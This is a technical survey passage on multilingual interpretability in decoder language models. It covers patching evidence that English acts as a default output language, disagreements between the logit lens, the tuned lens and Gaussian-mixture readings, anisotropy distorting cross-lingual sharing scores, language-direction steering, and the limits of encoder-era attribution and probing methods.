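The logit lens shows which words a state resembles, but not what the state does. Qian and Scherrer, in *Language Defaults Before Content*, therefore relied mainly on activation patching. They searched texts that exist in many languages for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Both runs have the same content, so copying a state from the successful run into the failing one can show what that state contributes. They did this for 22 pairs of translation directions.

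Every prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer changed the state at this last token, one layer at a time, and only while the model was choosing its first output token. A donor state from a successful run could supply the sentence's content, the language to write in, or both, so they compared four kinds of donor.

| Donor | What the failing run receives | What it rules out if it works as well as the matched donor |
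|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful run on the same sentence | (the standard of comparison) |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful run on a different sentence | That the effect comes from this sentence's content |
| Mean | The average of all successful states, rescaled to a typical length | That the effect depends on any individual sentence |
| Mean difference | Its own state, plus the average successful state minus the average failing one | That the effect requires overwriting the failing run's state |

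In six pairs, the successful direction led into English and the failing one into another language. Qian and Scherrer compared the patched output with a correct English translation using chrF++, which scores character and word overlap from 0 to 100. Patches before layer 15 raised the score by less than 2 points. The matched donor raised it by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. At layer 16 the shuffled donor, a state from an unrelated sentence, also raised it by 28.5, the mean donor by 31.8 and the mean difference by 29.4. The unrelated sentence worked as well as the right one, so patching at this layer switched the output to English but supplied no measurable content. Depending on the pair, between 68 and 94 per cent of outputs were in English.

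The main reason to call English a default, even though the donor prompts had asked for it, is that most other target languages behave differently. Successful patches into Chinese, Hindi or Russian mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24. If layer 16 simply held whichever language the prompt had requested, these patches should have worked there too.

Logit lens results suggest the same. When the prompt asked for Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, common English words had about 1 per cent of the probability at layer 16, 47 per cent at layer 22 and 3 per cent by layer 33. However, the source text in these prompts was English, which may have raised the probability of English words. The early group also includes German, so the default may extend to other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet.

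To isolate the effect of content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs of translation directions that shared a target language, so a patch could not improve the output by switching its language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35.

A reading-comprehension test gave a much clearer result. It used multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. The answers were letters, so there was no output language to choose. Accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17 with the matched donor, but stayed near 0.25, the level of guessing, with the shuffled and mean donors.

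This jump shows that the answer is available at the last token by layer 17. The model may have computed it in earlier layers, at positions that Qian and Scherrer did not patch. Their results therefore show the order in which the two signals take effect at one position, but they don't establish that the model selects English before it computes the answer.

The evidence is weaker for the last stage, in which the model settles on a target language around layer 24. Patches there switched 44 per cent of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12 per cent from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. Other positions, such as the name of the target language, may still carry the original instruction. The logit lens does support the timing. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic characters had at most 10 per cent of the probability up to layer 23, then 38 per cent at layer 24 and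 97 per cent at layer 33.

Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models.

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13. This makes the first two stages harder to separate. All three models are also small by current standards.

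Dictionary features could not reproduce the English signal. In Gemma, 76 to 97 per cent of outputs were in English after whole-state patches, but only 0 to 5 per cent were after interventions on selected features. The 50 best features reconstructed about 80 per cent of the difference between successful and failing states at layer 13, but only 48 per cent at layer 15, where the signal begins to matter. For closely related languages at layer 24, they reconstructed more than 90 per cent of the difference, yet patching there hardly changed the output language.

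The features also failed in Qwen, but Qwen's autoencoder reconstructs the states poorly. Llama's autoencoder was too inaccurate for the test. A better dictionary might succeed, but an account of Gemma's language choice that lists the active features in the present dictionary would omit much of the signal that can switch the model to English.

### Three claims about English

Discussions of this view often conflate three claims: that English words are readable in the middle layers, that English is the default output language, and that the model reasons in English.

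Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both provide good evidence that English words are readable in models trained mostly on English. The evidence is weaker for more multilingual models. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens on a word-translation task and found that English accounted for 48.5 per cent of the correct intermediate answers in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 30.7 per cent in Aya-23-8B. Most of the others were in other well-resourced languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that Aya-23 draws on several related languages when it translates. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with other methods and found that the amount of English detected also depends on the probe.

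Qian and Scherrer's patching results are the best evidence that English is a default output language, and the capital-city experiment by Schut and colleagues also supports this conclusion.

The claim that models reason in English has the least support. Schut and colleagues come closest to making it, and their steering results are the main argument for it. Wendler and colleagues explain their own findings without it. The English signal at layer 16 does not support the claim, because a state from an unrelated sentence supplies the signal equally well, so the signal cannot be the meaning of the sentence in English. None of the tasks required much reasoning.

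A more direct test would use distinctions that English lacks. French has one word for a river that flows into the sea ("fleuve") and another for a river that flows into a larger one ("rivière"). A model that generated French by way of English words should tend to confuse the two.

English is also not necessary for shared representations. Harrasse and colleagues found them in a model trained without any English, although the researchers allow that models trained mostly on English may still align with it. The two views are partly compatible, because a model can have shared concepts that lie closer to the words of its main training language. This would account for most of the findings above.

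### Finding where an answer went wrong

If a model first finds an answer and then puts it into the target language, it can fail at either step, and an explanation of a wrong answer should identify which. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a model has "Ottawa" in English in its middle layers but answers "Toronto" in Chinese. A list of the important words in the question would not show that the model had found the right city before giving the wrong one.

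Bafna and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using 400 words, three source languages and 36 target languages. They attributed a failure to translation if the right word had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the source. By this measure, translation caused more than half of the failures in 65 per cent of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78 per cent for Llama 3.1. It caused 91 per cent of Llama's failures from Spanish into Marathi. When the source language was Telugu, Aya-23 usually failed earlier, apparently because it did not identify the word's meaning.

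These figures probably overstate the role of translation. The model is counted as having found the answer if a correct word appears in any of dozens of languages, at any of several layers, while its final output has to match in one particular language. The instructions were also always in English, which may have made English more prominent in the middle layers. In a smaller test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, translation accounted for a lower but still high share of failures.

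This view is attractive in practice because it would let researchers read a model's middle layers in English without knowing the user's language. This might work for the nouns and verbs in a Tamil answer. It would probably work less well for the grammar, at least in models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Aya-23-35B, where function words seldom went through English in the languages Schut and colleagues tested. An English word in the middle layers may also be only the nearest label for the concept the model is using. If the lens shows "offer" while a model classifies a Tamil complaint as spam, a researcher would still have to change the internal state that the lens was reading and see whether the verdict changes.

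## The view that current measurements cannot decide between the two

When the logit lens finds an English word in a middle layer, the model may be working in English, or the lens may just be better at finding English than anything else. Nobody knows in advance which language, if any, an internal state belongs to, so researchers have no known cases on which to test a measurement method. On the third view, findings about shared concepts and about a detour through English depend too heavily on the method used to establish either one yet.

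Two studies from September 2026 make this case. Bayazit and colleagues applied three instruments to the same internal states and compared the languages each instrument detected. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four scores that researchers use to estimate how much a model shares between languages.

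### Three readings of one state

Bayazit and colleagues studied up to 12 decoders and 27 languages with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model.

The logit lens relies on an output matrix that training fitted only to the last layer's states. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They averaged the lens's word probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's real output. A lens with no built-in preference for particular words would give the same averages. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, on a scale where 0 means identical. By the same measure, the real outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

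The logit lens favours certain words whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues did not examine whether these words are English, but if they are, some English would appear in the middle layers for any input. The lens fails differently in BLOOM, where its top word in more than half the layers is often just the input token. A French text would then produce French words in those layers only because the lens returns the input.

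Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

pₖ = softmax(W · norm(Aₖxₖ + bₖ))

Training sets the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This removes most of the bias, but it can also hide a model's use of English. If a model passes through English on its way to a Chinese answer, the correction will tend to convert the English into Chinese, because it is trained to predict the Chinese answer from the middle state. The English step then doesn't show up in the measurement. Wendler and colleagues had already raised this worry.

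The Gaussian mixture ignores output words altogether. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected the states that texts in each language produce at a given layer, and summarised each language as a Gaussian, a cloud of points with a centre and a spread. If every language is equally likely beforehand, the probability that a new state x belongs to a language is

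P(language | x) = density of that language's cloud at x / sum of all the clouds' densities at x

Before fitting the clouds, they reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the states vary most. They kept enough directions to cover 98 per cent of the variance, which causes a problem discussed below.

Shani and Basirat found only weak signs of a dominant language in two small models, mGPT and BLOOM-1.7B. But in one set of results, the mixture assigned 35 per cent of Czech tokens from the middle layers to Hindi. It seems unlikely that a model processes Czech through Hindi, and Shani and Basirat suggest that the statistics of the Hindi script or the training data may be the cause. If the language had been English, the same figure would have looked like evidence that the model processes Czech through English.

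### How a state can lie near French and decode as English

In an invented example, a state has only two numbers. The first number averages 10 for French text and 2 for English text, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. It has no effect on the word scores. The second number is similar in both languages. The output matrix multiplies it by 3 to get the score for "flower" and by 1 to get the score for "fleur". A French text produces the state (9, 2).

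The first number is 0.5 standard deviations from the French centre and 3.5 from the English one, so the mixture gives French a probability above 0.99. If we ignore its rescaling step, the logit lens scores "flower" at 6 and "fleur" at 2, and gives English a probability of 0.98.

Both measurements are correct. The mixture finds the region where the state lies, and the lens finds the word that the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Neither shows which of the two numbers the later layers use. The two measurements could easily disagree on real states, since Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer state in Llama 2 points in directions that hardly affect the word scores.

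### Llama 2, Aya and Apertus

Bayazit and colleagues began with words whose translations they knew. For each layer, they added up the logit lens probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct word in a given language. When Llama-2-7B translated between pairs of languages that did not include English, English words had a relatively high probability in many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker again in Apertus-8B, where the target language also became dominant in an earlier layer. These models score 28, 40 and 53 per cent respectively on a multilingual question-answering benchmark, so the results so far seem to show less English in the more multilingual models.

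The results are less clear for open-ended text. Bayazit and colleagues gave the models questions in ten languages other than English, decoded short continuations from intermediate states, and ran a language-identification program on them. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than it had for single words. The tuned lens, applied to the same states, shifted towards the language of the question. The mixture also showed less English and more of the question's language, particularly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. In Llama 3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed English strongly in layers where the mixture already favoured the language of the question.

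The mixture also gave a different picture of each model from layer to layer.

| Model | English in word translation (logit lens) | Languages the mixture finds other than the prompt's own | Mixture's confidence in a single language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Strong | English and others | Falls near the start, recovers from the middle on |
| Aya-23-8B | Weaker | English, over a limited range of layers | Falls near the start, recovers from the middle on |
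| Apertus-8B | Weakest | Almost always languages other than English | Low until the late layers |

Even by the mixture alone, Apertus fits the English view poorly, because its states often resemble a language that is neither English nor the language of the prompt. The shared-mechanism view predicts mixing in the early and middle layers, but the mixture shows little sign of this in OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, and places its states firmly in one language at nearly every layer.

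More training does not make the methods agree. Bayazit and colleagues compared saved versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and the mixture and the logit lens seldom indicated the same language at any stage. They conclude that researchers should not treat the methods as interchangeable, and they don't try to determine which is right.

### Four scores for sharing

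Holmström and colleagues studied 21 decoders from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran the same 1,012 sentences through each model in ten languages and calculated four scores, each between 0 and 1. A higher score is supposed to mean more sharing.

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layout of the sentences in two languages. It is high if sentences that lie close together in one language also lie close together in the other.
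- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) takes one entry of the vector at a time and measures how closely its values on sentences in one language track its values on their translations. It then averages over all the entries, ignoring the sign.
- GMM dominance, named after the Gaussian mixture model, is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbours, drawn from all the languages, and counts how many other languages they come from.

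Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues introduced ILO in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025). It combines two quantities. The bridge score is the share of a language's tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. Reachability is the share of the other languages that turn up as a neighbour of any of its tokens. Then

ILO = 2 × bridge × reachability / (bridge + reachability)

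Holmström and colleagues used 10,000 tokens per language. With that many, nearly every other language will probably appear among the neighbours of at least one token, so reachability will be close to 1 and the ILO will depend mainly on the bridge score. In that case, an ILO of 0.44 means that about 28 per cent of tokens have neighbours from three or more other languages.

### What anisotropy does to the scores

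The internal states of language models lie in a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly in all directions. This property, called anisotropy, can make unrelated states look alike.

If two unrelated words have the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0), the vectors are at right angles and their cosine similarity is 0. If the model then adds 20 to the third entry of every vector, giving (1, 2, 20) and (2, −1, 20), the similarity rises to 400/405, or 0.99, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. At the layers where sharing peaks, Holmström and colleagues found average similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of states. A similarity of 0.95 between an Arabic sentence and its English translation may therefore be no evidence that the model represents the two alike.

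The variance can also be very uneven across the entries of the states, which affects the Gaussian mixture. For example, if the states have 1,000 entries, two with a variance of 30,000 and the rest with a variance of 1, those two account for 98.4 per cent of the total variance, so PCA keeps them and discards the other 998. If the model encodes the language of the text in the 998, the mixture cannot detect it.

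Qwen3-8B comes very close to this case. At the layer with the highest GMM dominance, PCA keeps two of 4,096 directions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language in such layers. The probes did no better than guessing on the retained directions but reached 96 to 99 per cent accuracy on the discarded ones. With ten languages, a token that carries no information about its language should fit some other language best about nine times in ten, which matches the model's GMM dominance of 0.90. The score is high because the method discards language information that the model still has.

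### XGLM-4.5B

Holmström and colleagues checked the scores against cross-lingual transfer, which is measured independently of the geometry. They trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, then tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is the model's average result in those languages.

| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Directions PCA keeps | Transfer |
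|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 3,477 of 4,096 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1,702 of 2,048 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.67 |

XGLM-4.5B was trained on text in 30 languages and OPT-6.7B almost entirely on English, but both score 0.03 on GMM dominance. XGLM transfers what it learns from English examples to other languages nearly as well as BLOOM-7.1B does, and it scores slightly higher than BLOOM on ILO. A researcher who saw only the GMM dominance score would conclude that XGLM keeps its languages apart.

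The two results for XGLM are compatible. PCA keeps most of XGLM's directions, so the mixture can separate the languages, and nearly every token fits its own language best. A token's state can clearly identify its language even when its nearest neighbours are in other languages. A probe on the full state identified the language with at least 96 per cent accuracy at every layer of every model, including those with the highest ILO. Identifying the language from a middle layer is therefore no evidence against shared concepts.

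The choice of score can also change what one concludes about training. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the smallest BLOOM model's GMM dominance rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. GMM dominance alone would suggest that tuning had created a shared space where there had been almost none.

### Which score predicts transfer

ILO ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the transfer score did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order). Holmström and colleagues then looked for other explanations. They corrected for size, because larger models might do better at everything, and repeated the analysis for each task, because a single task might drive the average. They also shuffled the transfer scores within model families, whose members share training data and design, to see how often chance alone would produce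 as strong a link.

| Score | Correlation with transfer | Corrected for size | Tasks with a significant link | Shuffles with as strong a link | Correlation without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 0.64 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 5.6% | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 93% | 0.11 |

Only ILO passed all three checks. The offset that inflates cosine similarity also barely affects ILO. Subtracting the average state from every vector changed it by at most 0.010 in any model.

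One model, XGLM-7.5B, does not fit the pattern. It has the lowest ILO in its family, only 0.24, but the best transfer score. This may be partly because its ILO was measured before it was trained on the tasks, and its transfer score afterwards. That training raised its ILO by between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the task, while the typical change across all models and tasks was about 0.02.

Transfer may also be an unreliable measure of sharing. A model may do well in Turkish because it saw a lot of Turkish, or because Turkish and English share some tokens, rather than because it shares concepts between them. Holmström and colleagues say that transfer is not ground truth, and they recommend ILO without calling it a validated measure of sharing. Five families is also a small sample, and all ten languages are fairly well resourced, so the ranking may not hold for the languages where researchers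 most need a reliable score.

A more basic limitation is that ILO cannot settle the dispute over English, because even a perfect measure of mixing cannot distinguish a shared mechanism from an English one. ILO counts neighbours from any other language, so it would be high whether a model moved all its languages into a neutral space or moved them all towards English. Tokens from different languages would mix in both cases.

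In one analysis, a language's alignment with English, measured by ANC, predicted transfer to that language better than its average alignment with all the other languages did. But the models had just learned the tasks in English, so we would expect this result under either view.

### What the disagreement is evidence of

Two instruments may disagree because they are correctly measuring different things, as in the example of the two-number state, whereas the sceptical argument depends on at least one of them being unreliable. Bayazit and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They found that each instrument gave similar curves for a given model across subject areas and sets of languages, which would be surprising if the readings were mostly noise. On this account, "which language is this state in?" is a badly posed question because it combines two questions with different correct answers: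 what kind of text the state resembles, and which words it would produce.

This works well for the logit lens if one claims only that English words are readable, but less well for the mixture. Bayazit and colleagues also used PCA at 98 per cent, the step that left two directions in Qwen3-8B. They interpret the mixture's low confidence in the early and middle layers as a sign that languages mix there, but a collapse onto a few directions without language information would also lower its confidence. The two studies have no models in common, so Holmström's results can't show whether this happened in Apertus or Aya. Reporting how many directions PCA kept at each layer would help and would take almost no extra work.

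The sceptics are right to doubt figures such as the share of words a model "chooses in English", and comparisons of such figures between models, because a different lens could change them a great deal. But some of the evidence for the other two views doesn't come from reading a model's internal states.

### Interventions as a referee

Neither Bayazit and colleagues nor Holmström and colleagues tested interventions, such as patching a state or steering a model along a language direction. Lindsey and colleagues did intervene, and the dispute over lenses and clouds doesn't undermine their result, because it is based on the model's answers.

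Interventions can also check a measurement tool. Belrose and colleagues removed individual directions from the states of a small Pythia model. Directions that had a larger effect on the tuned lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that the lens responds to information the model uses, though the test did not concern languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) combines patching with the logit lens to study translation, using phrases whose word order differs between languages.

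Interventions need careful controls too, because their results can be misleading without them. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the translation tool from AI agents that openly translate tasks into English before planning. At first, this seemed to help all four models. After the researchers matched the runs for length, removing the tool made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages in the three models that relied on it heavily, but not in the fourth. These agents translate in their visible actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about their internal states.

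In a similar experiment on internal states, researchers could remove the direction that the logit lens decodes as English while a model answers a French question in French. If the English words are a by-product, the answer should hardly change. If the model needs them to represent the meaning, the answer should get worse. However, it should also get worse if the model uses shared concepts that happen to lie close to English words, as Wendler and colleagues believe. No change would be more informative, but only if the researchers removed the direction at every position and layer where it might matter. *Language Defaults Before Content* warns that a patch with no effect at one position does not rule out the same signal elsewhere.

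## Whether methods built for encoders can explain generated text

Researchers developed input attribution and probing for language models largely on encoders, then applied them to decoders when those became the standard. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by the type of model they explain. It lists LIME, SHAP and classifier probes under encoders such as BERT. Its decoder list includes a couple of newer attribution techniques, but most of the entries analyse prompts, elicit reasoning traces or locate mechanisms. Palikhe and colleagues trace the difference to training. An encoder learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, so every token gets a vector that reflects its whole context, and such vectors are comparatively easy to analyse.

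### What probing found in mBERT and XLM-R

Google trained mBERT on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without marking which language a text was in or which sentences were translations of each other. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Pires, Schlinger and Garrette trained mBERT further to label parts of speech in one language and tested it in another. After training on Urdu alone, it labelled 91 per cent of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. After training on English, it labelled 87 per cent of words correctly in Bulgarian but only 49 per cent in Japanese, which Pires and colleagues suspect is due to differences in word order.

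They also compared internal states directly. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence in 5,000 English-German pairs, then calculated the average difference between the English and German vectors. When they added this difference to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time, except in the lowest layers. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers, possibly because the model needs language-specific information there to predict a missing word. Harrasse and colleagues later used dictionary features to find a similar rise and fall in decoders.

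*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) trained probes to read sentence structure in one language and tested them in another. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) reports that subtracting each language's average vector makes the representations more neutral between languages. *Cross-neutralising* (2020) used this kind of subtraction to test whether two languages encode a grammatical property in the same way. If Spanish and another language do, subtracting the average Spanish vector from the other language's states should also damage a probe for that property. In XLM-R, subtracting the Spanish average lowered the score of a probe for definite articles by an average of 0.81 in languages that treat them as Spanish does, and by 0 in the rest. This test is closer to an intervention than ordinary probing is, but it measures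 the effect on the probe, and the model itself might not use the information.

According to Resck and colleagues, by 2022 researchers had probed multilingual models for metaphors in Spanish, Russian and Persian, and had used probing to study when in training abilities begin to carry over between languages.

Most of this work relied on at least one of four things that a decoder lacks: a vector for the whole sentence, attention in both directions, a mask token seen during training, and a single output to explain.

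### Choosing a vector in a decoder

In a decoder, the vector for "apple" in "She ate the apple yesterday" can reflect "She ate the" but not "yesterday". Averaging a decoder's token vectors would therefore mix vectors that reflect one word with vectors that reflect the whole sentence, so researchers usually use the last token's vector instead.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, probed five decoders from the Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,496 true and false English statements about which country a city is in and translated them into 15 languages with Google Translate. For each language and layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. In the last layer of Gemma-7B, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time in English, German and French,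 76 per cent in Chinese and Hindi, and 70 per cent in Tamil.

The method clearly works in a decoder for at least some languages, but the results for the others are hard to interpret. In Qwen-7B, the Tamil probe scored 39 per cent. A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50 per cent, and with roughly 300 test statements, a score that low is unlikely to be due to chance, so the probe's errors probably have a systematic cause. Errors in the machine translations could also lower the scores in languages such as Oriya and Burmese, even if the model handles correct sentences well.

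The last token is also a different kind of word in different languages. "The city of Lyon is in France" ends with the country, but the Hindi version ends with the verb, and in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, the last token may be only a fragment of a word. Li and colleagues justify using the last token by citing the general belief that it integrates everything before it. Its representation can draw on all the earlier tokens, but it only has to help predict what comes next, and it may keep less of the sentence in one language than in another.

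Probes of individual words face a related difficulty. Tamil normally puts the verb at the end, so a decoder's state at the Tamil word for "apple" cannot include information from the verb, while its state at the English word can. The two states would differ even in a model that handled both languages identically.

More recent work still finds that probes partly carry over. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covered six languages and five models, probes trained to recognise grammatical sentences in one language often worked in another, though less often than within a single language. The size of the drop varied widely between models. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) again uses the last token's vector to represent the sentence, this time to identify its language at each of 268 layers from six decoders.

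Diffusion language models may bring back attention in both directions. They start from a masked or noisy sequence and refine all of it over many steps, so a position can draw on text to its right. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracks each token's contribution across layers and refinement steps. When a model had to fill in a missing sentence, it used the text on both sides of the gap. How much it relied on that text was related to the quality of the filled-in sentence only late in the process, so an explanation of such a model has to specify the step as well as the words.

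### A property that can be decoded need not be used

Holmström and colleagues found that probes can identify the language of a text at every layer of a decoder, but the model may not use that information. Srivastav (2026) investigated whether it does in *Steering the Language Axis*, using seven decoders with about 1 to 27 billion parameters.

For each layer, Srivastav collected last-token states for thousands of sentences in two languages. Principal component analysis gave 150 directions, and Srivastav chose the one that best separated the languages. Call it d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the state:

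new state = old state + α × Δ × d

Here Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d, so α = 1 moves a state by the typical gap between them. Ablation does the opposite and removes whatever the state has along d, relative to the average state μ:

new state = old state − ((old state − μ) · d) d

Steering Qwen 3.5-2B towards Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4 per cent of the characters in its answers to English prompts Chinese. A random change of the same size produced only 2.7 per cent Chinese characters, so the effect is specific to the direction. An α of 5 is far outside the normal range, but some other language switches worked with an α of 1 or 2.

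Without ablation, the same model wrote 89 per cent Chinese characters on Chinese prompts. Removing the language direction in the early and middle layers left this share almost unchanged. Only removal at the last of the 24 layers had a large effect, reducing the share to 17.6 per cent and pushing the output towards English. A language probe's high accuracy on an early layer therefore does not show that the model relies on that direction there.

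The early layers may still use information about the language. Srivastav removed only one direction at one layer, and the model may store the same information along other directions. A change at the last layer also acts almost directly on the word scores, so it reveals little about how earlier layers determined the output language. Srivastav concludes that the direction is causally useful but not strictly necessary, and is probably part of a more distributed representation.

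The steering results add support for the idea that English is a default. In all eight comparisons involving English, steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent difference of this kind. However, a change of language is a crude measure of success. On 200 English science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because it formatted answers badly. With strong steering, the model produced Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

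### Removing a word without a mask token

Attribution by deletion and erasure tests for faithfulness both depend on removing words. With mBERT, a researcher can replace a word with the mask token, which appeared constantly in the model's training. A decoder normally learns only to continue text, so a sentence containing "mask" markers is unlike its training data.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such sentences are for two versions of Gemma-2B, one they had trained to classify particular kinds of text and the ordinary instruction-following version. For each version, they found the level of surprise (the negative log-likelihood) that only 1 per cent of normal texts exceed. They then altered film reviews and counted how many of the altered reviews exceeded that level. The figures depend on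 which attribution method chose the words to alter, so the table gives the range over three methods.

| What replaced the chosen words | Abnormal reviews, trained classifier | Abnormal reviews, instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| A mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Words from an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Masking part of the input and measuring the drop in confidence, as was done with encoders, still seems acceptable for a decoder trained for one classification task. For instruction-following decoders, the kind most people use, the drop might only mean that the masked text is unlike the model's training data.

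The editor in the last row is a second language model that fills the gaps with fluent text. It receives the masked review and the opposite verdict, and might turn "The film was dull" into "The film was charming". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh let it rewrite the 10 per cent of words that an attribution method ranks highest, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 50, stopping if the verdict changes. With a good attribution method, fewer words should need rewriting to change the verdict. The attribution methods ranked similarly under different editors, but masking and deletion gave inconsistent rankings on the instruction-following model.

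On film reviews, the best attribution method for the instruction-following model needed to change 40.8 per cent of the words on average, only slightly fewer than the 44.8 per cent needed when words were chosen at random. On news articles, no method reliably beat random choice. The 50 per cent limit compresses these differences, and Gemma-2B is small, but the results are a reason not to assume that an attribution method that works on a classifier will also work on a chat model.

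An editor also has to produce good text in the user's language, which will be hardest for low-resource languages. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that ReAGent, another attribution method for decoders, gets its replacement words from RoBERTa. RoBERTa is an encoder trained on English, so this version of ReAGent relies on an encoder to explain a decoder and would need a different model for Tamil.

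### Five choices behind an attribution score

When a decoder writes a paragraph, someone has to choose which part of it to explain. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), the user picks a sentence of the answer, and a separately trained model estimates which sentences of the prompt influenced it. The method needs only the text of prompts and answers, so it can work on commercial models whose internals are closed. Rezaee and colleagues call the results observational and do not claim to identify causes.

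Another option is to explain why the model wrote one word instead of another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this by subtracting an alternative word's score from the score of the word the model chose. In a multilingual model, comparing "noir" with "blanc" (white) could help explain why the model chose that colour, while comparing it with "black" could help explain why it wrote in French.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question they answer. This specification, called an attribution contract, has five elements, whose initials spell "scope".

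| Element | What the researcher specifies | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | A word's raw score, its probability, or the logarithm of its probability |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | Nothing, or the text written so far |
| Output | The part of the result to explain | One word, or the whole answer |
| Process | How the model generates | Token by token, or by diffusion |
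| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and earlier generated words |

In Nguyen's example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" and writes "Le chien est noir." Even with the same model, prompt and attribution method, at least three settings are reasonable.

| Setting | Output to explain | What stays fixed | What can receive credit | Where the credit goes |
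|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Mainly "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt | Mainly "black" |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The whole French sentence | The prompt | The prompt words behind the translation as a whole |

Fixed text stays in the model's input, but the method doesn't vary it or attribute any of the score to it. In the span-level setting, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, each calculated given the ones before it.

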